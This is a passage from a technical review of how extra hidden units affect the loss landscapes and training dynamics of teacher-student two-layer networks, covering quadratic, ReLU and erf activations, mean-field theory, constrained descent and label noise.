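Extra ReLU units make local minima with nonzero loss rarer, but for some teachers, no number of extra units removes them all. With Gaussian inputs, a student with quadratic units reaches zero loss from almost every starting point if it is at least as wide as its teacher. For other activation functions, the known proofs require either a very large or infinite number of units, or a starting point already very close to zero loss.

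### How a second quadratic unit opens a way out

Let the columns of a matrix $W$ be the student's weight vectors, scaled to absorb the readouts and the factor $\sqrt N$. The output of a quadratic student is then

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^K (w_k\cdot x)^2=x^\top Z\,x,\qquad Z=WW^\top .$$

The teacher has a matrix $Z^*$ of the same kind. Because the output is linear in $Z$, the squared loss is convex in $Z$ and never rises along the straight line from $Z$ to $Z^*$. The loss is not convex in $W$, since $w$ and $-w$ give the same output but their midpoint gives an output of zero.

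A narrow student may be unable to follow the straight line from $Z$ to $Z^*$. With $K$ units, $Z$ has rank at most $K$, meaning that it acts on at most $K$ independent directions, but the matrices along the line may have a higher rank.

For example, suppose the inputs are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the teacher has one weight vector, $(1,0)$, so the labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. A one-unit student with weight vector $(0,\sqrt{2/3})$ outputs ⅔, ⅔, 0 and ⅔, so its squared errors add up to 5/3. This student is at a spurious local minimum. Changing its first component to a small value $a$ turns it towards the teacher and reduces the error on the third input, which lowers the sum by $2a^2$. But the change also pushes the first two outputs apart, which raises the sum by $4a^2$.

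Now give the student a second unit, silent at first. If this unit grows to $(t,0)$, it adds $t^2$ to the first three outputs and does not push any of them apart. The sum of squared errors falls by about $\tfrac{10}{3}t^2$. In terms of $Z$, the student can now follow the straight line

$$Z_s=\begin{pmatrix}s&0\\0&\tfrac23(1-s)\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0\le s\le1,$$

which has rank 2 everywhere except at its ends. Along it, the sum of squared errors is $\tfrac53(1-s)^2$.

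In *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training*, Simon Martin, Francis Bach and Giulio Biroli prove a general version of this for any smooth loss that is convex in $Z$. Suppose the student's weight vectors are linearly dependent, so that some linear combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, equals zero. For any vector $u$, adding a small multiple of $u$ to each weight vector, in proportion to its coefficient, changes $Z$ only by a multiple of $uu^\top$. At a local minimum, no such change can lower the loss, so by convexity the loss is the lowest that a quadratic network of any width could reach.

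A student with $N$ inputs and $K$ hidden units has no spurious local minima if $K\ge N$, whatever the training data. When $K>N$, this is because the hidden units' weight vectors must be linearly dependent. When $K=N$, the vectors can be independent, but then a zero gradient in $W$ implies a zero gradient in $Z$. Martin, Bach and Biroli credit Du and Lee with proving in 2018 that $K\ge N$ is enough. For a student with 784 inputs, this guarantee requires at least 784 hidden units, even if the teacher has only two.

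### With Gaussian inputs, the teacher's width is enough

On the population loss with Gaussian inputs, the requirement falls from $N$ units to $M$. With $\Delta=Z-Z^*$, the loss is

$$\epsilon=\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2+\tfrac12(\operatorname{Tr}\Delta)^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$. Martin, Bach and Biroli prove that gradient flow then reaches $Z=Z^*$ with probability one whenever $K\ge M$, if the starting weights come from a distribution with a density. If the teacher has more units than there are inputs, $N$ student units are enough, because $Z^*$ is only an $N\times N$ matrix. The condition is therefore that $K$ is at least the smaller of $M$ and $N$.

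The proof first finds every critical point. At each one, the eigenvectors of $Z$ are also eigenvectors of $Z^*$. The student either leaves out an eigenvector altogether or includes it with eigenvalue $\mu_k+\tau$, where $\mu_k$ is the teacher's eigenvalue and

$$\tau=\frac{\text{sum of the teacher eigenvalues left out}}{2+\text{number of eigenvectors included}} .$$

If the student leaves out a strong eigenvector while including a weaker one, shifting some weight to the strong one lowers the loss, so the point is a saddle. A student with $K\ge M$ is at a local minimum only when it includes all the teacher's eigenvectors. A narrower student recovers the $K$ strongest eigenvectors, and its loss is positive but the lowest possible at that width. With Gaussian inputs, a quadratic student therefore has no spurious local minima at any width.

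Surplus units slow the final stage of convergence. In the rates below, $\mu$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $Z^*$, and time refers to gradient flow on half of $\epsilon$, the loss that Martin, Bach and Biroli use.

| Widths | Upper bound on the loss at late times |
|---|---|
| $K\ge N$ and $M\ge N$ | order $e^{-8\mu t}$ |
| $K=M<N$ | order $e^{-4\mu t}$ |
| $K>M$ and $M<N$ | order $t^{-2}$ |

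In the last case, $Z$ starts with more positive eigenvalues than $Z^*$ has, and the surplus ones must shrink to zero. Near zero, each shrinks at a rate proportional to its own square, so it falls as $1/t$ and the loss falls as $t^{-2}$. Simulations with $M=N/4$ and $K=N/2$ agree with this exponent, which is the same as for soft modes between erf copies. A student with exactly as many units as its teacher learns fastest, but in practice nobody knows $M$ in advance.

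The same threshold holds when $K$, $M$ and $N$ all grow in proportion (the extensive-width limit). Martin, Bach and Biroli prove this for orthonormal teacher vectors and orthonormal starting vectors. Training takes a time of order $N$, and the normalised overlap between $Z$ and $Z^*$ then approaches 1 if $K\ge M$ and $\sqrt{K/M}$ otherwise.

### Extra quadratic units barely shorten the plateau

A student that is guaranteed to reach zero loss may still spend a long time on a plateau first. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, by Dario Bocchi and colleagues, studies quadratic students trained with online SGD. The teacher vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, $K$ and $M$ stay fixed as $N$ grows, and the readout weights are $1/K$ in the student and $1/M$ in the teacher.

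At the start, the student vectors are almost perpendicular to the teacher's. The student vectors' lengths adjust quickly until each squared scaled length is $K/(K+2)$, while their directions hardly change. On the plateau that follows, each overlap with a teacher vector grows exponentially and independently of the others, so one unit's alignment does not speed up another's.

Bocchi and colleagues found numerically that the best learning rate is proportional to $K$. With that scaling, and for small starting overlaps of standard deviation $s$, the loss falls from its plateau value by an average fraction of

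$$4s^2\,\frac{e^{16t/M}-1}{\dfrac{2}{K+2}+\dfrac2M}.$$

The student's width appears only in the formula's denominator. If we extrapolate the formula with $M=3$ and $s=0.01$ (typical for 10,000 inputs), a student with infinitely many units halves its loss only about 7% sooner than one with three.

After the plateau, a student with $K\ge M$ descends to zero loss, but its units need not match the teacher's. Suppose a teacher has weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A student with the vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ computes the same function, because

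$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2 .$$

Any rotation of the student's units among themselves leaves the output unchanged, so the zero-loss settings form a continuous surface of dimension $KM-M(M+1)/2$. For $M=3$, the dimension is 3 when the student also has three units and 12 when it has six. Surplus units also add $(N-M)(K-M)$ directions in which the loss has zero curvature, even though moving along them changes the output.

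Bocchi and colleagues find that the starting weights determine where on this surface the student ends up. They start the student vectors orthogonal and of equal length and use a small learning rate. Let $R$ be the $K\times M$ matrix of student-teacher overlaps. The matrix $R(R^\top R)^{-1/2}$ stays constant throughout training and gives the zero-loss point closest to the starting weights. In a numerical test with $K=6$ and $M=3$, the student ended at the predicted point. Students with other starting overlaps also reached zero loss, but at different points.

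### With finite data, extra width can require more examples

The guarantee for $K\ge M$ applies to the population loss. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) instead studies gradient flow on a fixed training set, with $K$ and $M$ proportional to $N$ and the number of examples proportional to $N^2$. The loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum equals the trace of $Z$, so the penalty favours matrices with few non-zero eigenvalues.

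By their account, late training behaves as though the student were fitting the teacher's matrix plus a random symmetric matrix, which is larger when there are fewer examples. Gradient flow subtracts a constant $q$ from every eigenvalue of this noisy matrix, then keeps the $K$ largest of those still positive. If no more than $K$ are positive, adding units changes nothing. The number of positive eigenvalues is therefore the minimum width, $K_{\min}$. A student with at least this many units reaches the lowest penalised loss available to a quadratic network of any size.

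This minimum width can be well below $N$ and still exceed $M$. In simulations with $M=0.3N$, a student with $K=0.35N$ was narrower than the minimum at most of the sample sizes tried. A student below the minimum ends with a higher penalised loss than a wider one. A separate calculation, for training with added random noise, suggests that the narrower student still finds the lowest loss possible at its width.

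A student narrower than $K_{\min}$ can nevertheless recover the teacher, and may need fewer examples to do so. When the labels are clean and the penalty is close to zero, the formulas of Martin and colleagues give the following for a teacher with $M=0.3N$:

- A student with $K=M$ needs about $0.255N^2$ examples, which is the number of free parameters in the teacher's matrix.
- The requirement rises with width until $K\approx0.54N$, where it reaches about $0.327N^2$.
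- Beyond that width, further units do not raise it at all.

With 100 inputs and 30 teacher units, this is roughly 2,550 examples for the narrowest student and 3,270 for any student with more than 54 units. Without a penalty, Martin and colleagues conjecture that wide students require more examples, up to about $0.378N^2$.

These results rely on methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. The calculation replaces the matrices $xx^\top$ with Gaussian random matrices and assumes that the late stages of training do not depend on the early ones. Simulations, mostly with 100 inputs, agree closely with the predictions.

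Quadratic units avoid the specialisation stage that other activation functions have to go through. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) analyses general activation functions with $K$ and $M$ proportional to $N$. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, at which point it has recovered the teacher's weights only up to a rotation. The higher-order parts of the activation function later drive specialisation. The student is exactly as wide as the teacher, so the analysis does not cover surplus units.

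### Infinitely many units leave no direction uncovered

For activation functions such as ReLU, the best-known global guarantee comes from mean-field theory, which replaces the list of hidden units with a continuous distribution. Two papers from 2018 set out this approach: *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach, and *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, by Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen.

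Only a ReLU unit's direction and mass matter, so we can describe a very wide student by how much mass it has in each direction. The output is linear in this distribution, so the loss is convex in it, just as the quadratic loss is convex in $Z$. If the loss is positive, shifting this distribution towards the teacher's must lower it. But gradient flow can only turn and resize the student's existing units, so the proof must show that there is always some unit that would lower the loss if turned or resized.

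Chizat and Bach argue by contradiction. Suppose training settles at a positive loss. Then there must be a region of directions in which a small unit, with a readout of the right sign, would lower the loss by growing. Any such unit already there grows exponentially, because it gains mass at a rate proportional to its mass. It also turns towards directions where growth lowers the loss more, so it stays in the region. This continued growth contradicts the assumption that training had settled.

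The remaining step is to show that the region always contains such units. Gradient flow moves neighbouring directions continuously, so if the units cover every direction at the start, they still do at any later finite time, although they may become sparser in some directions and denser in others.

The theorem assumes that training converges to some distribution and that the loss varies smoothly with a unit's direction. It shows that the limit then has the lowest possible loss. For ReLU units, the population loss is smooth in this way when the inputs are Gaussian, but the loss on a finite data set is not. This is why even an infinitely wide student can get stuck above the lowest possible loss on Boursier and Flammarion's three data points.

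Mei, Montanari and Nguyen prove that a partial differential equation for the distribution of the hidden units' weights closely describes SGD when the student is wide and the steps are small. They also prove that SGD with random noise added to the weights converges to nearly the lowest loss. The noise keeps units spread over all directions, so the starting weights do not have to cover every direction.

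Neither paper gives a width that is usable in practice. Zhou, Ge and Jin point out that mean-field results often need infinitely many units, or a number exponential in the relevant parameters. Covering every direction takes a very large number of units in high dimensions. With 100 inputs, one would have to draw more than $10^{31}$ random weight vectors, on average, to find one within 30° of a given direction. Training may need far fewer units, because their weight vectors turn during training, but the proof does not give a number.

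### Why finite-width traps do not contradict the theorem

The trap that Zimmermann and colleagues found exists at every finite width. It is compatible with the mean-field theorem, which rules out convergence to a positive loss for an infinitely wide student that starts with units in every direction. The trapped student has no units near 240°, the direction that would let it escape. The infinitely wide student always has some units there, and they would grow before it could settle in the trap.

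The limit of $2M$ directions also applies to students that reach zero loss, so a student can succeed even when its units gather in a few directions. It risks failing if the units leave a useful direction before the loss reaches zero.

A student with finitely many units has gaps in its covering from the start, and these gaps can widen as the units cluster during training. The mean-field theorem avoids this by taking the width to infinity before the training time. It suggests that training from a spread-out start gets trapped less often as the student gets wider, but it doesn't give the failure rate at $K=100$ or $K=1{,}000$.

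### A guarantee for students that are already close

Zhou, Ge and Jin prove a guarantee that holds for every width $K \ge M$ if the loss is already small. They again use absolute-value units and Gaussian inputs, and they set each student readout equal to the length of its unit's weight vector. The teacher vectors must have lengths within fixed bounds, and no two may lie along nearly the same line.

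Under these conditions, there is a threshold $\epsilon_0$ below which the gradient satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla\epsilon\rVert\ge c\,\epsilon$$

for some constant $c>0$. The gradient therefore cannot vanish until the loss does, which rules out both spurious minima and saddles at positive losses below $\epsilon_0$. Gradient descent with a small enough step size takes the loss from there to zero, and every unit that remains active ends up along the line of a teacher vector. Neither $\epsilon_0$ nor $c$ depends on the student's width.

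The inequality is weaker than the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which Safran and colleagues showed fails for ReLU students with surplus units. It requires the squared gradient norm to be at least proportional to $\epsilon^2$ rather than $\epsilon$. It therefore guarantees only that the loss falls at least as fast as $1/t$ under gradient flow, rather than exponentially.

The proof relies on the creases of the absolute-value units, where their output bends sharply. If no student unit has a crease within a small angle $\theta$ of a teacher unit's crease, the student's output is almost straight there, and the mismatch leaves a loss of at least order $\theta^3$. A small loss therefore means that every teacher unit has a student unit close by. Zhou, Ge and Jin also show that the weight vectors of the student units closest to a teacher unit, each multiplied by its readout, must add up to nearly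 the teacher unit's vector. Moving the nearby student units towards their shares of that vector, while shrinking the others, then lowers the loss.

The threshold in the proof, $\epsilon_0$, is proportional to $M^{-162}$ and to the 36th power of the smallest angle between teacher vectors. For two perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1, it is about $10^{-42}$, ignoring constants, which is far below Sandbrink and colleagues' threshold of $10^{-18}$. The proof probably requires a student to be closer than is really necessary.

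Zhou, Ge and Jin also describe ways to start below the threshold. One is to choose the units' directions at random and fit their lengths by least squares. This turns the local theorem into a global guarantee at a finite width, but the required number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With the same two teacher vectors and only two inputs, the bound is more than $10^{42}$ units. A more elaborate method first estimates the space that the teacher vectors span and places random units only there, so the required number grows exponentially with $M$ instead of $N$.

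The theorem does not apply directly to ReLU students, which can reach zero loss with units that match no teacher direction. Zhou, Ge and Jin give two ways to extend it. One is to subtract the best linear fit from the labels, which leaves a teacher made of absolute-value units. The other is to give the ReLU student a linear skip connection. Zimmermann and colleagues proved a guarantee for such students that holds at any loss but requires the teacher vectors to lie in a plane. The local theorem covers teachers in any number of dimensions, but only when the loss is below $\epsilon_0$.

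For plain ReLU students, any similar threshold would have to shrink as the teacher grows, because the loss at the spurious local minimum that Arjevani and Field analysed falls roughly as $1/M$.

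## How do the teacher and the training rule change the outcome?

Most of the ReLU results so far concern one kind of teacher, with orthogonal weight vectors, no biases and readouts of 1. When such a teacher had fewer than six units, Safran and Shamir found no runs that got stuck, even when the student had the same number of units as the teacher. Students of less regular teachers can fail with only two hidden units. In the training rule, changing the learning rates can change which minimum a run reaches, though it doesn't move the minima themselves. Constraining the weights can make zero loss impossible for the student.

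### Easy and hard teachers

Sandbrink and colleagues trained students on three kinds of random teacher. Each teacher had either two inputs and 2 to 16 units, or four units and 2 to 16 inputs. They used ten teachers of each kind for every combination of inputs and units.

- Maximally dissimilar teachers have weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible. Half of their readouts are 1 and half are −1, and their biases vary.
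- Standard teachers have normally distributed weights, no biases, and readouts of either sign.
- Minimally dissimilar teachers have weight vectors that all lie within 22.5° of a common direction. Every readout is 1, and the biases are evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5.

Each student was first trained by gradient flow on 10,000 Gaussian inputs with noiseless labels, then by a second-order optimiser, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Successful runs all reached final losses below $10^{-18}$, far lower than those of the other runs.

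The table gives success rates among completed runs for students as wide as their teacher. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped curve like erf.

| Activation | Teacher units | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| ReLU | 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| ReLU | 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| ReLU | 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
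| Softplus | 4 | 2 | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Tanh | 4 | 2 | 82% | 67% | 38% |

The kinds of teacher rank in the same order in every row, and for softplus the success rate is eight times as high with the easiest kind as with the hardest. The success rate falls as the teacher gets more units. It rises with the number of inputs at first, but for four ReLU units it drops between 8 and 16 inputs, to 63% for standard teachers.

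Four random vectors in 16 dimensions are fairly close to orthogonal. That 63% therefore means nearly orthogonal weight vectors do not guarantee zero loss for a student if readouts differ in sign, biases are trainable and the data set is finite.

The results for ReLU teachers with 16 units are too incomplete to interpret. Of 1,500 runs for each kind of teacher, only about 300 finished. The figure of 1,500 is also unexplained, since ten teachers with the stated 50 students each would make 500 runs.

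Part of the difference between teachers comes from how closely a random student resembles the teacher before training. Sandbrink and colleagues pair the student units with the teacher units in the best possible way and add up the pairs' similarities. For two teacher vectors in a plane at an angle $\theta$, and two student vectors in random directions, the expected total is

$$\frac{8}{\pi^2}\,\sin\frac\theta2 ,$$

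if one ignores the readouts. If the teacher vectors coincide, it makes no difference which student unit goes with which, and the average similarity is zero. If they point in opposite directions, the better pairing gives an average of 0.81.

Among students of the same teacher, a higher starting similarity predicted success better than chance. But starting similarity can't explain the differences between rows of the table, because it increases with the number of teacher units while success falls. With more inputs, starting similarity shrinks towards zero, while success at first rises.

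### Units that leave the data

A bias lets a ReLU unit's crease move away from the origin, to a signed distance of $-b/\lVert w\rVert$ along its weight vector. On a finite data set, the crease can move past the last data point. If the unit is then off for every input, it has zero gradient and never recovers. If it is on for every input, it adds only a linear function to the output. Its crease may move back among the data, but if its readout has the wrong sign, the remaining error can push the crease further out.

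Sandbrink and colleagues call a spurious minimum out of bounds if it has a unit whose crease has all the data on one side, and interior if every crease has data on both sides. Students of maximally dissimilar teachers had fewer out-of-bounds units than students of the other two kinds of teacher, and more of these students ended in interior minima.

Out-of-bounds minima do not exist for the population loss with Gaussian inputs, because some inputs lie beyond any crease. In practice, this may make little difference. A Gaussian input exceeds 4 in a given direction with probability about 0.00003, so there is a 73% chance that none of 10,000 inputs does. A unit whose crease has moved that far hardly affects the population loss, and gradient flow would bring it back very slowly.

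A one-unit student of a one-unit teacher shows how a crease gets there. Suppose the readout always takes its best value for the current first-layer weights. If $g$ and $g^*$ are the activities of the student and teacher units, the loss is then

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\text{silent}}}=1-\frac{\langle g\,g^*\rangle^2}{\langle g^2\rangle\langle g^{*2}\rangle},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{silent}}$ is the loss of a student that always outputs zero. With infinite Gaussian data this loss has no spurious minima. But if the student starts at a large angle to the teacher, its crease first moves far out and only later comes back. On a finite data set it could lose contact with the data on the way.

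With ordinary gradient flow on finite data, success depended strongly on the starting angle. Students that started with the wrong readout sign failed at every angle. The second result follows from a conservation law. For a ReLU unit with a bias, gradient flow keeps

$$v^2-\lVert w\rVert^2-b^2$$

constant, which extends Wang's imbalance to units with biases. The students in this experiment started with $|v|=\lVert w\rVert=0.1$ and $b=0$, so the constant was zero. Their readouts could reach zero only if $w$ and $b$ reached zero too, and gradient flow cannot get there in finite time. None of these readouts could change sign, and a single ReLU unit with a negative readout cannot match a teacher with a positive one.

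### Two student units on one teacher unit

Interior minima appear even with two ReLU units in each network and no biases. Sandbrink and colleagues again assume infinite Gaussian data and readouts that always take their best values. With two inputs, the loss then depends only on the directions of the two student units, so the researchers could map it completely.

If the teacher's readouts have the same sign, every tested starting point led to zero loss at all 16 tested angles between the teacher vectors. If the readouts have opposite signs, training can end in spurious minima where both student units align with the same teacher unit and neither matches the other teacher unit. Learning biases slowly did not move the student units out of these minima. The share of starting points that end in these minima shrinks as the angle between the teacher vectors grows.

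In ordinary training on finite data, the order was reversed, and same-sign teachers had slightly lower success rates than opposite-sign ones. The likely reason is that the idealised version rules out the failures that affect same-sign teachers most. Its readouts correct their signs at once, and its infinite data leave no room for out-of-bounds minima. (The main text says at one point that more students of opposite-sign teachers get stuck as the angle grows. The appendix reports the reverse, which also fits the idealised calculation.)

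Larger teachers show the same split. To separate the effect of directions from that of signs, Sandbrink and colleagues made all the readouts of maximally dissimilar teachers positive and gave minimally dissimilar teachers an even mix of signs. Both changes produced teachers almost as hard as the original minimally dissimilar ones, so a teacher was easy only if both its directions and its signs varied. Students of the same-sign teachers often had units out of bounds, whereas mixed signs in the minimally dissimilar teachers led to more interior minima.

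### Faster readouts and slower biases

If readouts with the wrong sign drive creases out of the data, then making the readouts learn faster and the hidden biases learn more slowly should help. Sandbrink and colleagues multiplied the learning rates of the readouts and the output bias by up to 10, and divided the rate of the hidden biases by the same factor. Success rose substantially for all three kinds of teacher, mainly because fewer units went out of bounds. Success fell when they sped up the hidden biases instead.

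Using separate learning rates only changes which starting points lead to a minimum. It does not remove any minima, because gradient flow still stops exactly where the gradient is zero, and a point that no small change can improve is still a minimum.

The conservation law suggests how much the readout rate could matter. With learning rates $\eta_v$, $\eta_w$ and $\eta_b$, the conserved quantity becomes

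$$\frac{v^2}{\eta_v}-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\eta_w}-\frac{b^2}{\eta_b},$$

and a readout can change sign only if this is negative. A larger $\eta_v$ makes that more likely. Take a student with two inputs and four hidden units, zero biases, and normally distributed weights with the variances of the widely used Glorot scheme (⅓ for each first-layer weight and ⅖ for each readout). About 67% of its units can change sign at equal rates, and about 94% can if the readouts learn ten times as fast.

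Adam, an optimiser that adapts each weight's step size separately, did not improve on gradient flow in the test with four teacher units and two inputs. Adam does not obey the conservation law that locks the readout signs, so locked signs cannot be the only obstacle. With Adam, the biases also move as readily as the other weights, and creases may still move outside the range of the data before the readouts adjust.

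### How much extra width a hard teacher needs

Sandbrink and colleagues tabulate success rates only for students as wide as their teacher. The best evidence on wider students comes from *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023), which studied a varied family of teachers. Students without surplus units got stuck at high losses. Sandbrink and colleagues report that, in these experiments, even students twice as wide as their teacher rarely matched the hard teachers. Students four times as wide reliably reached near-zero loss.

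For a 17-unit teacher, that would mean 68 student units. When the teacher vectors were orthogonal, 19 student units were nearly always enough. The one or two extra units that usually suffice for an orthogonal teacher may therefore be too few for a less regular one.

Counting critical points does not predict the outcome any better. Şimşek and colleagues count the sets of positive-loss critical points that a wide student inherits from narrower ones, and compare them with the sets of zero-loss settings. The zero-loss sets outnumber the others once the student is about 1.5 times as wide as the teacher, whatever the teacher's weights. But teachers of the same size differ greatly in difficulty, and with some of them, students well beyond that width still fail to reach zero loss. Martinelli and colleagues found that surplus width does predict success across their teachers, but noted that the count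 ignores the dynamics of training.

A rough calculation with readout signs shows why a student might need several times the teacher's width. If all four of a teacher's readouts are positive and each student readout keeps its random starting sign, the student needs at least four positive readouts, ignoring solutions that combine a reversed unit with a linear correction. That happens in 6% of students with four units, 64% of those with eight and 99% of those with sixteen. The actual success rate for minimally dissimilar ReLU teachers was 31% at equal width, so many readouts must change sign during training. Still, if each unit has a sizeable chance of becoming useless, a larger teacher requires more spare units.

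Surplus units can also be harmless when their creases move outside the range of the inputs. Martinelli and colleagues list such units in students very close to zero loss. They also list units with zero weights and a non-zero bias, which add a constant that the output bias can cancel. A student with $L$ surplus units can have up to $L$ units like these and still reach zero loss, while a student with exactly $M$ units usually cannot reach it with even one.

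The optimiser also affects how close a wide student's loss gets to zero in a finite time. When several student units copy the same teacher unit, the loss grows only as $a^4$ or $a^3$, where $a$ is the size of their disagreement, so under gradient flow it falls only as a power law in time. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to choose its step. Each step multiplies $a$ by ⅔ if the loss is $a^4$ and by ½ if it is $a^3$, so the loss falls exponentially, by a factor of about 5 or 8 per step. A second-order final phase like the one Sandbrink and colleagues used can therefore bring a loss below $10^{-18}$ far sooner than gradient flow alone, if the run is not in a trap.

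### Four versions of descent

Huang and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, with 17 orthogonal ReLU units and no biases, and changed the training rule. They compared plain descent, which trains only the first layer, with descent on both layers, descent that holds every student vector at its starting length, and descent that also keeps the student vectors orthogonal. The table gives the share of 10,000 runs that they counted as reaching the global minimum.

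| Training rule | $K=17$ | $K=18$ | $K=19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
| Both layers | 13.24% | 67.91% | 99.48% |
| First layer, fixed lengths | 14.12% | 58.35% (positive loss) | did not converge |
| First layer, orthonormal | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |

For plain descent, Huang counts any loss below $10^{-3}$ as reaching the global minimum. This threshold is far looser than $10^{-18}$ but adequate here, because the lowest trap for this teacher has a loss of about 0.012.

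Training the readouts makes no difference at equal width, as expected. Slightly changing a ReLU unit's positive readout has the same effect as rescaling its weight vector, so every trap for fixed readouts remains a trap when the readouts are trained. Training the readouts mattered more in the experiments with random teachers because many readouts had to change sign.

The paper gives two figures for plain descent with two surplus units, 77.50% and 99.63%. Training both layers seems to help a great deal if the first is right, but there is no gain if the second is, and the second fits Safran and Shamir's runs better. The appendix that breaks down the plain-descent runs stops at one surplus unit and does not explain why the figures differ.

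When the student and teacher have the same number of units, fixing the lengths of the student's weight vectors does no harm, because the teacher's vectors have the same length. It seems to help with smaller teachers. With eight units in each network, 95% of runs succeeded with fixed lengths and 86% without. With ten units, the rates were 76% and 66%. In the six-unit trap described earlier, the unit that pointed the wrong way shortened its weight vector, which made its error easier to offset. Fixed lengths prevent this shortening, which may be why fewer runs get stuck.

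### Why orthonormal descent failed

At $K=M=17$, runs of orthonormal descent ended with losses between 0.18 and 0.30. Zero loss was possible under the rule's constraint, because the teacher vectors are orthonormal and the student's vectors could match them. With two units in each network, the same rule reduced the loss to about 0.001.

Huang and colleagues suggest that student units normally need to become correlated with one another on the way to a solution, which the orthonormality constraint prevents. A more specific cause may be their printed update rule, which removes from each unit's step every component along any of the student vectors. Orthonormality doesn't require removing all of these components, since two vectors can rotate together in the plane they share and stay at right angles. The rule lets the student change the space its vectors span, but not rotate the vectors within that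 space.

If training aligns the student's space with the teacher's and makes the sum of the student vectors equal the sum of the teacher vectors, the gradient lies entirely within the student's space. The training rule then removes the whole gradient, and training stops. With two units, only the correct arrangement meets both conditions, apart from the order of the units, but with 17 units a continuous family of wrong rotations also meets them. A typical wrong rotation has a ReLU loss of about 0.17, just below the losses in the simulations.

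If the simulations followed the printed rule, they failed to reach zero loss because of that rule, not because of orthonormality itself. In that case, calling the error irreducible means only that this rule cannot remove it.

### When the constraint rules out zero loss

If the student has surplus units and every ReLU unit is fixed to have a readout of 1 and a weight vector of scaled length 1, no training rule can bring the loss to zero. This follows from a lower bound on the loss that depends only on the average outputs of the two networks. The bound is derived here and does not appear in Huang and colleagues' paper.

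For Gaussian inputs, the weighted sum in each unit has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output of a ReLU unit is then $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$, whichever way its weight vector points. The student's average output therefore exceeds the teacher's by $(K-M)/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Since the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average,

$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\frac12\left(\frac{K-M}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)^2=\frac{(K-M)^2}{4\pi}.$$

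The bound is about 0.080 for one surplus unit and 0.318 for two. It grows with the square of the number of surplus units, so extra width makes the outcome worse. It applies to every teacher with unit-length vectors and readouts of 1, and to every starting point, learning rate and training time.

The simulations fit the bound. With $M=17$ and $K=19$, Huang and colleagues found a lowest loss of about 0.355, and roughly 48% of runs ended between 0.365 and 0.370. For students with one surplus unit, they counted a run as reaching the global minimum if its loss was below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.123, depending on the width. The 58.35% in the table is therefore the share of runs that reached the lowest positive loss level, and none of them reached zero.

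They chose these thresholds by inspecting histograms, and the resulting percentages can be erratic. With one extra student unit, the supposed success rate is 97% for a teacher with two hidden units, 51% for three and 99% for four.

Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining error to surplus units that cannot be switched off, even when the student has retrieved all the teacher units perfectly. They are right about the surplus units, but the loss they measured is too low for perfect retrieval. If 17 student units matched the teacher exactly, the output of the two surplus units would be the whole error, and the loss would be at least 0.5. The measured loss of 0.355 is possible only because the other units turn slightly away from the teacher vectors and offset part of the surplus output. They cannot offset the excess in the average output, because turning a unit does not change its average.

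With one teacher unit and two student units, a student with one perfectly aligned unit has a loss of 0.25, wherever the other unit points. The loss is lowest, at about 0.153, when the two units compensate for each other by pointing about 43° from the teacher vector, on opposite sides of it.

Making the readouts trainable removes the problem, because the student can then silence a surplus unit whatever the length of its weight vector. Fixed readouts of $M/K$ also work if $K$ is a multiple of $M$, as in Richert and colleagues' rescaled students. A trainable output bias would not be enough. It could correct the average output, but if no two teacher vectors lie along the same line, only one student unit of length 1 with readout 1 can match each teacher crease, so any surplus unit would still add a crease.

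Erf units behave differently because their average output is zero. If their lengths and readouts are all fixed at 1, two surplus units can point in opposite directions and cancel exactly, so zero loss remains possible. A single surplus unit has no other surplus unit to cancel it, and its fixed length prevents it from having zero output, so zero loss is impossible by the parity argument given earlier for erf units. With one teacher unit and two student units, the lowest loss is about 0.017, reached when each student vector is at 60° to the teacher's. A third student unit makes zero loss possible again. For a ReLU student under the same constraint, a third unit would instead raise the lower bound from 0.080 to 0.318.

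## Why can each surplus unit add error when the labels are noisy?

Label noise can leave a student with a positive loss even if training never gets stuck and no constraint rules out zero loss. In online SGD, the noise in each label perturbs the weights of every unit, including surplus units that aren't needed to match the teacher. Goldt and colleagues calculated the error that remains when the learning rate is constant and the readouts are fixed at 1, and found that it grows with each surplus unit.

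Their teacher has $M$ orthogonal weight vectors of scaled length 1, and the label noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

### How noise moves the end point

Suppose an erf student has one surplus unit, and its other $M$ units match the teacher exactly. Let $q$ be the squared scaled length of the surplus unit's weight vector. Near zero, the erf activation is almost a straight line with slope $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For small $q$ and a small learning rate, the update rule then gives

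$$\frac{dq}{d\alpha}=-\frac4\pi\,\eta\,q+\frac2\pi\,\eta^2\sigma^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of examples seen so far, divided by $N$.

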